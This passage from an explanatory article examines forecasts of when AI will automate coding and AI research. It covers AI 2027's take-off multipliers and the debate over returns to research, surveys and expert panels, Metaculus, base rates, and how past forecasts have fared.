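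The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two calculations from surveys, which gave 26 and 24. The first started with human researchers who work 30 times faster but have no extra chips. Informal polls suggested that such researchers would make progress about 7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then reduced the result for lack of diversity. For the second, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone had 30 fast copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average answer of about 5 to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5.

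The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the approach behind the coder's multiplier of 5 gave an implausible result for the researcher, which suggests that 5 may be too high.

The last two multipliers are extrapolated from the survey to abilities beyond the human range. The median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would make progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers all had median taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best, so the forecast multiplies the previous multiplier, 25, by about 10. For artificial superintelligence, it multiplies the result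 by another 8.

The simulation treats all these multipliers as certain, which Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed to lack of time. The date ranges in the table therefore reflect uncertainty only about the human-only times. The estimate of 26 had a 90% range of 8 to 139. If the multiplier at the start of the second step were anywhere in that range and grew tenfold during the step, the step would take between three weeks and eleven months.

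The AI Futures Project later became more cautious about how much AI speeds up research before full automation. This was a large part of why its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had.

### When research speeds itself up

Tom Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), treated take-off as a problem in economics. It modelled AI progress through computing power and software efficiency, with better software feeding back into further research. The main model was not meant to predict what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. For that period, Davidson gave a 65% chance to a "software-only singularity", in which software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If that happened, his median estimate was that effective compute would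 grow between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

Whether this happens depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so each doubling of effort takes as much work as everything before it. The model uses this to represent ideas becoming harder to find.

With human researchers, progress then slows unless the workforce keeps growing. Once AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. If *r* is 2, software doubles twice when cumulative effort doubles, so the workforce becomes four times as productive. The next doubling of effort needs twice as much work, but this workforce finishes it in half the time. If *r* is 1, the extra work and the extra productivity cancel out, and software improves at a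 steady exponential rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table shows how long a 1,000-fold improvement in software, or about ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took two months. For simplicity, it assumes that *r* stays constant, chips do not limit research, and companies can use each improvement immediately.

| Value of *r* | Length of each software doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
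|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 5 months |
| 2 | 71% | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 13 months |
| 1 | 100% | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 107 months |

All the values above 1 lead to a fast take-off, so forecasters whose estimates of *r* are all above 1 can disagree widely about its value and still expect one. A modest disagreement matters far more when some estimates are above 1 and others are below it. In practice *r* should fall as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion would eventually slow.

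Davidson, who continued this work at the research organisation Forethought, lowered his best guess for *r* from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by spring 2025. By then, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he gave a 50% chance that full automation would squeeze three years of normal AI progress into one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson among studies of the historical record which found that better algorithms do not accelerate progress by themselves. An explosion needs an additional feedback loop, such as AI doing more of the research.

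Kokotajlo and Lifland's value of 4 comes from a rough calculation. They assumed that automating the median researcher at a leading AI company takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best takes another five. Going from ten years to fifteen is 0.6 of a doubling in cumulative effort. Their survey suggested that this jump in skill would make research about five times faster, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4.

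If matching the best researcher takes ten more years instead of five, *r* falls to 2.3. By the same reasoning, the human time for the next step rises from 19 years to 60, and with the same multipliers that step takes eleven months instead of under four. The estimated speed of take-off therefore depends largely on a guess about how long one stretch of research will take.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with Davidson about what counts as an improvement in software. He mainly estimates how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. They would also estimate how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match a new AI, which they think could be a vastly larger number. They compare this to how the world's best chess player could study for billions of years and still not match the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for such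 gains, but they think this is too small an increase. Their argument is plausible, but they admit that this kind of improvement is harder to measure, so their higher value is based on less data.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for research's dependence on experiments and data. They expect that even if *r* started above 1, it would soon fall, and the total gain in efficiency would be less than tenfold.

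### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If coding takes up half of a research project and becomes instantaneous while the rest goes at its old speed, the project finishes only twice as fast. In the discussion thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contributor imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI greatly speeding up all but ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

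The blog post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this objection to the take-off forecast. AI research includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and much else, and the post questions whether AI would speed up every part enough for a multiplier of 2,000. It also describes the forecast as a long series of intuitive guesses, each of which depends on earlier ones.

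Kokotajlo and Lifland had already replied that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research without running them any faster, because it would learn more from each one. The blogger answered that good choices can't make up for every slow task, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

Commenters then pointed out that the milestones already rule out slow tasks. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's whole job thirty times faster, so no part of the job stays at human speed. The blogger conceded that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones.

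This reply largely answers the objection to the later multipliers, but it makes the human-only times harder to estimate. If one kind of research work proves hard to automate, the superhuman AI researcher arrives later, and four years may be too short for the work that precedes it. The reply also doesn't answer the objection to the coder's multiplier of 5, since humans may still have to choose the experiments when coding is automated.

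### Scarce chips and harder ideas

Faster researchers still need enough chips to run their experiments, however the milestones are defined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If researchers cannot replace experiments with more thought, a larger AI workforce will spend most of its time waiting for results.

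In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

One rule of thumb, which the METR researcher Thomas Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, estimates the speed-up in research by multiplying the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55 by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of research, and about 350 times faster to increase it 25-fold, if the rule held that far. A workforce thirty times as fast and thirty times as large may be able to achieve that. But if labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than the rule assumes, the pace of research would level off however many AI researchers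 the company had.

New algorithms may also depend on growth in computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster in large training runs than in small ones. If many new algorithms help only at larger scales, a company that stopped scaling up would eventually run out of benefits from them. This would be a problem for the AI 2027 method, which assumes no growth in training compute. Another possible explanation for the evidence is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because companies were scaling up, and they might find different ones if growth stopped.

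The AI 2027 method already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which is part of why its human-only times grow from 4 years to 95. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, raise a different possibility, that an AI agent working on an algorithm may quickly find all the improvements within its reach and then contribute little. They compare the agent to a robot helping to pick apples, starting from several researchers' observation that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If agents do run out of improvements in this way, a multiplier measured while the easy ones last would be too high for the work that remains.

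AI's help may also be uneven. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one. That process soon accounts for hardly any of the training cost, so improving it further makes little difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI begins to help with the other process too. They also think AI could become much better at optimizing algorithms and other easily checked tasks while improving more slowly elsewhere. This matters most for the last step in AI 2027, because artificial superintelligence must outdo people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that extending superintelligence from AI research to all these tasks would require a jump only about half as large as the one from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher.

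### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without growth in other inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

**return to research × increase in research effort per point of AI ability × points of AI ability gained from better algorithms > 1**

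The return to research corresponds to *r*. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while research effort also roughly tripled. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold improvement in algorithms is worth about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit on the natural-logarithm scale that the model uses. For the product to exceed 1, each point of ability must increase research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

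For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7. For the condition to hold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual effect was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, even assuming a speed-up they considered very likely to be an overestimate.

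The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If it were 2, as Davidson once guessed for *r*, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. This comparison is rough because Davidson's value includes an allowance for new capabilities that the model may already count elsewhere. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

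In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called these estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Even if the condition fails, progress can still be fast. Companies keep buying chips and hiring people, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as another feedback loop but leave it out of their calculation.

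### Measuring the speed-up

The calculation above depends on a speed-up that engineers reported themselves, and such reports can be unreliable. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers thought AI was making them about 20% faster.

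METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

By then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part. METR therefore considers the result a likely lower bound and expects the problem to get worse as AI improves.

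In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code that people produce instead of from self-reports or trials. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken up half of researchers' time and that AI gave no help with the rest. In a standard economic model, research output then grows as the square root of code output, so each researcher accomplishes about 2.8 times as much.

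This result depends little on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't easily do so, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must be making coding extremely fast to explain the increase in code. A smaller speed-up is enough if extra code substitutes easily, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. The gain in research stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over the range Kwa considers most plausible. Allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7.

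A more serious uncertainty is whether eight times as much code is eight times as useful. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If half the new code had no value and the rest were 1.5 times longer than necessary, useful output would have grown only 2.7-fold, and research output per person about 1.6-fold. Kwa thinks a gain below 2 is unlikely and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

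Research depends on chips as well as researchers, so the progress multiplier rises by less than output per researcher. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher makes research and development about 1.8 times faster. This fits with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

Kwa's model also gives a rough check on AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and then became 100 times faster, each researcher would accomplish ten times as much, and research would go about 3.5 times faster. With a starting multiplier of 3.5 instead of 5, the step to a superhuman AI researcher would take six months rather than 4.8.

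If the rest of a researcher's work were a strict bottleneck, as in the simplest version of Amdahl's law, each researcher could accomplish at most twice as much. Research would then go less than 1.5 times faster, and the step would take about eleven months. But under a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is therefore evidence against the strict version, unless most of the additional code contributes little to research.

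## What do surveys, forecasting panels and crowds say about the same dates?

The forecasts described so far come from small groups of people who model AI progress one step at a time. Other forecasters don't model these steps. They combine many people's estimates of when AI will reach a milestone, or they look at how long similar developments took. An error in one step can't spoil such a forecast, but outsiders have less reasoning to check. Most of these forecasts are later than those of the AI Futures Project. Their medians run from 2028 to the end of the century, depending on who answers and on the exact question.

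### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues.

Respondents to the survey estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which requires machines that are both better and cheaper than human workers. They also estimate when full automation of labour will arrive, meaning the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply. For both questions, they are told to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

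| Answers collected | Every task: 50% chance by | Years away | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last row comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that survey round in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered.

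The two dates in each row should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they note that only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give later dates.

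Some evidence supports the earlier date. Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for every task than to the 93-year forecast for every occupation. But this calculation assumes that people can judge what fraction of the work is done, which is about as hard as giving a date.

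Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would assign a 10%, 50% or 90% chance to the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in a 2019 survey, where asking for years made the forecast waiting time 57% shorter.

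*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023, which show the effect before anyone fits a curve to them.

| Event | Median answer when asked for years | Median answers when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance after 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 50% chance after 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

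Neither form is clearly right, so AI Impacts combines them by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The type of curve it uses can match only two of the three answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such errors make little difference to the overall result.

Averaging the forecasts has a larger effect. Researchers disagree so strongly about full automation that their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. An average falls between the clusters and matches almost nobody's view. It also rises very slowly, because the doubters' probabilities stay low for centuries. With AI Impacts' method, the estimated chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

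Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has little confidence that the median is better than the average, but is much more confident that a summary should show the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. He also found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the later date for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier one.

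### Who answers, and what they take the question to mean

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. This may make the survey's forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they have chosen to work at places that expect rapid progress, so it isn't obvious which group to trust more.

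Respondents may also pay little attention to the definition. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and the median answer was 2060. The 2016 survey set a harder target, every task, yet its median was 2058 when they analysed it in the same way. They also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

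A poll from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median respondent expected it within five years. The poll's definition is looser than AI Impacts', its sample is small, and its respondents had seen almost two more years of progress. Any of these could account for the earlier dates.

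### Panels of experts and proven forecasters

Grace and colleagues point out that AI experts are not necessarily expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares AI experts with superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well at predicting other events. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same experts repeatedly, so changes of mind are easier to see than in surveys that draw a new sample each time.

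The Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

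The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to drop when quoting the date. An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. This calculation is rough, because it combines two medians that may come from different people, but the experts' median date without the condition must be later than 2050.

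This forecast differs from the AI Futures Project's partly because the two define their milestones differently. A company could have an automated coder years before AI outperformed top lawyers, doctors and accountants at everything they do at a desk. But the AI Futures Project expects the later milestones to follow quickly, so the definitions can't explain the whole difference. The two groups must also disagree about when AI will automate research, how fast take-off will be, or both.

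The wording about panelists agreeing avoids the problem of who decides whether AGI has arrived, but it also produces answers that people misread. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute's forum post about the panel, originally presented one such answer as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say AI progress by 2030 best matched a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Someone certain that the rapid scenario would not happen could still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. The Institute corrected the post after criticism that seems to have come partly from titotal, who had also criticized the AI 2027 models.

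Panels have doubted a fast take-off as well as early dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even then they thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, while Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman AI researcher would make software progress 25 times faster.

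Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had similar doubts. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an even chance of being broadly correct. Many researchers evidently find the feedback loop plausible but don't expect it to work within months.

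### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and update the forecast at any time. The site combines the forecasts and later scores them against what happened. In a copy of its question list from 26 July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

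Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND. The crowd responds to news far faster than a survey can, but a 37-year shift in six years also suggests that its forecasters knew little about the date in 2020.

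A public forecasting question needs a test that an outsider can check, so Metaculus has to replace the broad idea of AGI with a list of concrete requirements. AI might meet these while still being unable to do many jobs. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes such forecasts earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because one list is harder to meet than the other.

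Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on settled questions, but most of those were about nearer and more ordinary events, and its AGI forecasts can't be scored yet. Few people bet on AGI dates in prediction markets because their money would be tied up for years, so somebody with a stake in an AI company could move the price.

### Past technologies

Forecasters can also start from a base rate, which is how often an event happened in comparable past cases. This method doesn't require anyone's opinion about AI, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are comparable.

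The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when something has been tried many times and has never succeeded:

**chance of success within the next m tries = m ÷ (n + m + 1)**

Here n is the number of failures so far. If each year since AI research began in the mid-1950s counts as one failed attempt at human-level AI, n is about 70. The rule then gives a 12% chance of success in the next ten years, and the chance reaches 50% after 71 years, near the end of the century.

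Now suppose that a try is a fixed amount of research effort. The chance reaches 50% when researchers have doubled the total work done in the field's history. If effort grows by 20% a year, that takes less than four years, so the median falls around 2030. The two ways of counting tries give dates almost seventy years apart from the same history, and the rule doesn't determine which is right. The rule also ignores how close the failed tries came to succeeding.

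Past technologies are more informative about how fast AI will spread once it exists. Sarma and colleagues cite economic histories of American manufacturing in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. The post gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it.

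AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies can deliver it over the internet without rebuilding factories. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. But even a ten-year delay in adoption would put transformative AI well after the milestones in AI 2027, which a single company can reach internally. So an economist who expects little effect on employment before 2045 and an engineer who expects AGI in 2030 could both be right.

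### How much does agreement between the methods count for?

Surveys, crowds and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates since 2020. Sarma and colleagues conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", though they add that all the methods have serious limitations.

The methods are less independent than they appear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027, gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. He bases this largely on METR's time horizons and refers to the AI Futures Project's models for AI's effect on research. If he entered his forecast on Metaculus, it would count as one more forecast in the crowd, although it is based mostly on evidence the sequence forecasters had already used. Other forecasters read the same benchmark results, and anyone on Metaculus can read AI 2027.

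Shared evidence limits how much a forecaster gains by combining methods. If each of n methods has a typical error of σ years, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

**typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)**

If four methods are each typically wrong by ten years and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by five years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average is typically wrong by 8.8 years, and adding more methods of the same kind could never bring that below about 8.4.

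Shifts in the same direction are even weaker evidence, because one surprise can move every forecast at once. The largest shift in AI Impacts' surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If researchers and crowds all moved their dates earlier because of ChatGPT, their shifts are one piece of evidence, not several. The groups might be right to react to it, but they could also all overreact.

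Sarma and colleagues' other conclusions need some checking. According to the review, language models did most of the drafting and human researchers corrected errors in several rounds, but some errors remain in its account of the AI Impacts surveys. It gives the effect of framing as 10 to 15 years, but the 2023 survey found 17. One passage also gives the wrong definition for the survey. That definition, AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey carried out in 2012 and 2013.

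A more serious mistake is the review's description of full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers put full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence even though AI Impacts had told them to ignore adoption, so the gap remains unexplained.

The review is more convincing when it argues that forecasters of AGI have no settled forecasts by which to judge their calibration. It also cites research by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that people tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. AI Impacts' surveys have not followed this pattern so far, since the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18. If the next survey also gives about 18 years, the pattern will look more plausible.

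The December 2024 survey is among the least likely of these forecasts to echo the sequence forecasters, because AI Impacts collected the answers three months before METR published its time-horizon study and four months before AI 2027 came out. The early date also means that respondents had not seen the progress of 2025 and 2026. The survey's median of 2042 for every task supports the view that human-level AI could arrive within a few decades, but gives little support to a date in the late 2020s.

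## How have these forecasts fared so far?

Nearly all the dates forecast for the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are still in the future, so they can't be scored yet. But many older predictions have passed their dates, AI 2027 included smaller predictions for 2025 and 2026, and its authors have published new median forecasts every few months.

### Older predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test of human-like conversation about 30% of the time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. To compare these 95, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median year.

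In a 2012 review of AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts contradicted one another widely, that no group of predictors stood out, and that recent predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Predictions tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, but the data did not support it.

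Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts do no better than anyone else has not held up. Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced it in 2016 to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. Their database also consists of published statements, and someone who expects AI in two hundred years has little reason to publish a date, so early dates are probably over-represented. The failed predictions are still a reason to doubt forecasts that give only a date for human-level AI. Forecasts that give a sequence of milestones have an advantage because people can check them along the way.

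Kokotajlo had published an earlier sequence, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described AI's development year by year from 2022 to 2026. He anticipated popular chatbots, models that do better by reasoning in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports to China. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories much more completely than they have.

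That is a good record for such a detailed story, but it is only one story, and people probably remember it because it did well. It also ends before AI automates any research, so its record is weak evidence of how well Kokotajlo can predict take-off.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress in 2025 with AI 2027's predictions and found that, on the quantities they could measure, it was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. This is consistent with AI Futures Project's April 2026 statement that the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

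By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate to 70–90%. The same calculation then puts the coder between mid-2027 and the start of 2028, and the superhuman AI researcher between late 2027 and August 2028.

If both grades are averages since April 2025, progress must have accelerated in 2026. At 65% of the story's pace, events would have been about six months into the story by the end of 2025. At 80%, the middle of the later range, they would have been about thirteen months in by mid-August 2026. AI would therefore have made about seven months of the story's progress in seven and a half months, which is almost the story's pace.

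The authors graded their own forecast, choosing which quantities to count and how to combine them. They were not obviously lenient, since they reported that events were behind the forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in late 2025, also judged that AI was somewhat behind the story, although Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on his draft.

In his post, Greenblatt also tested Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 by working out what would have to happen first, using a compressed version of AI 2027's timetable. Engineers at a leading company would have to work 1.8 times faster in March 2026, almost 3 times faster in June and about 5 times faster in September. By September, AI would also have to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take people many months. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance.

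Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's prediction mainly because the trend in METR's time horizon pointed to much slower progress. Extending that trend gave an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. METR's measurements passed that level by May, about seven months earlier than the trend implied. Anthropic's staff were also reporting a fourfold speed-up in coding by April, ahead of the timetable, though such reports are unreliable. The prediction is still open, because Greenblatt's test for calling it clearly false was whether AI still could not automate AI research in July 2027.

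### How the authors' medians have moved

The table shows the forecasters' medians. The first row is for the superhuman coder and the later rows are for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone. A dash means there is no comparable median.

| Forecast published | Coder: Kokotajlo | Coder: Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | – |
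| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Kokotajlo: about the end of 2028 |
| 10 November 2026 | – | – | All authors: probably in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The medians moved one to two years later in December 2025, mainly because the new model used a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. The forecasts also switched to an easier milestone, which should have made the dates earlier, so the authors' views changed more than the table suggests.

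In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. They had switched to METR's updated task set, added three newly tested models and shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens ten doublings by 15 months if the rate stays constant. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The shorter doubling time, which was supported by new measurements, therefore moved his date more than his impression of one model did.

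The authors described their August revision as slight, although Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months. They had added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and had stated explicitly that their forecasts assumed the fastest feasible development. If a previous median had allowed for the chance of a deliberate slowdown, removing that allowance would move the median earlier even without any news about AI. Their uncertainty remained very large, with 80% intervals for the automated coder running from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

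The November revision was the largest. In August, Lifland had put the automated coder at January 2030. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, so his date for it must have moved at least two years earlier in twelve weeks. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In January, Kokotajlo's median date for this was December 2030. Lifland and colleagues published the update quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and named a new assessment of Anthropic by METR as the biggest reason for the change.

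### METR's assessment of Anthropic

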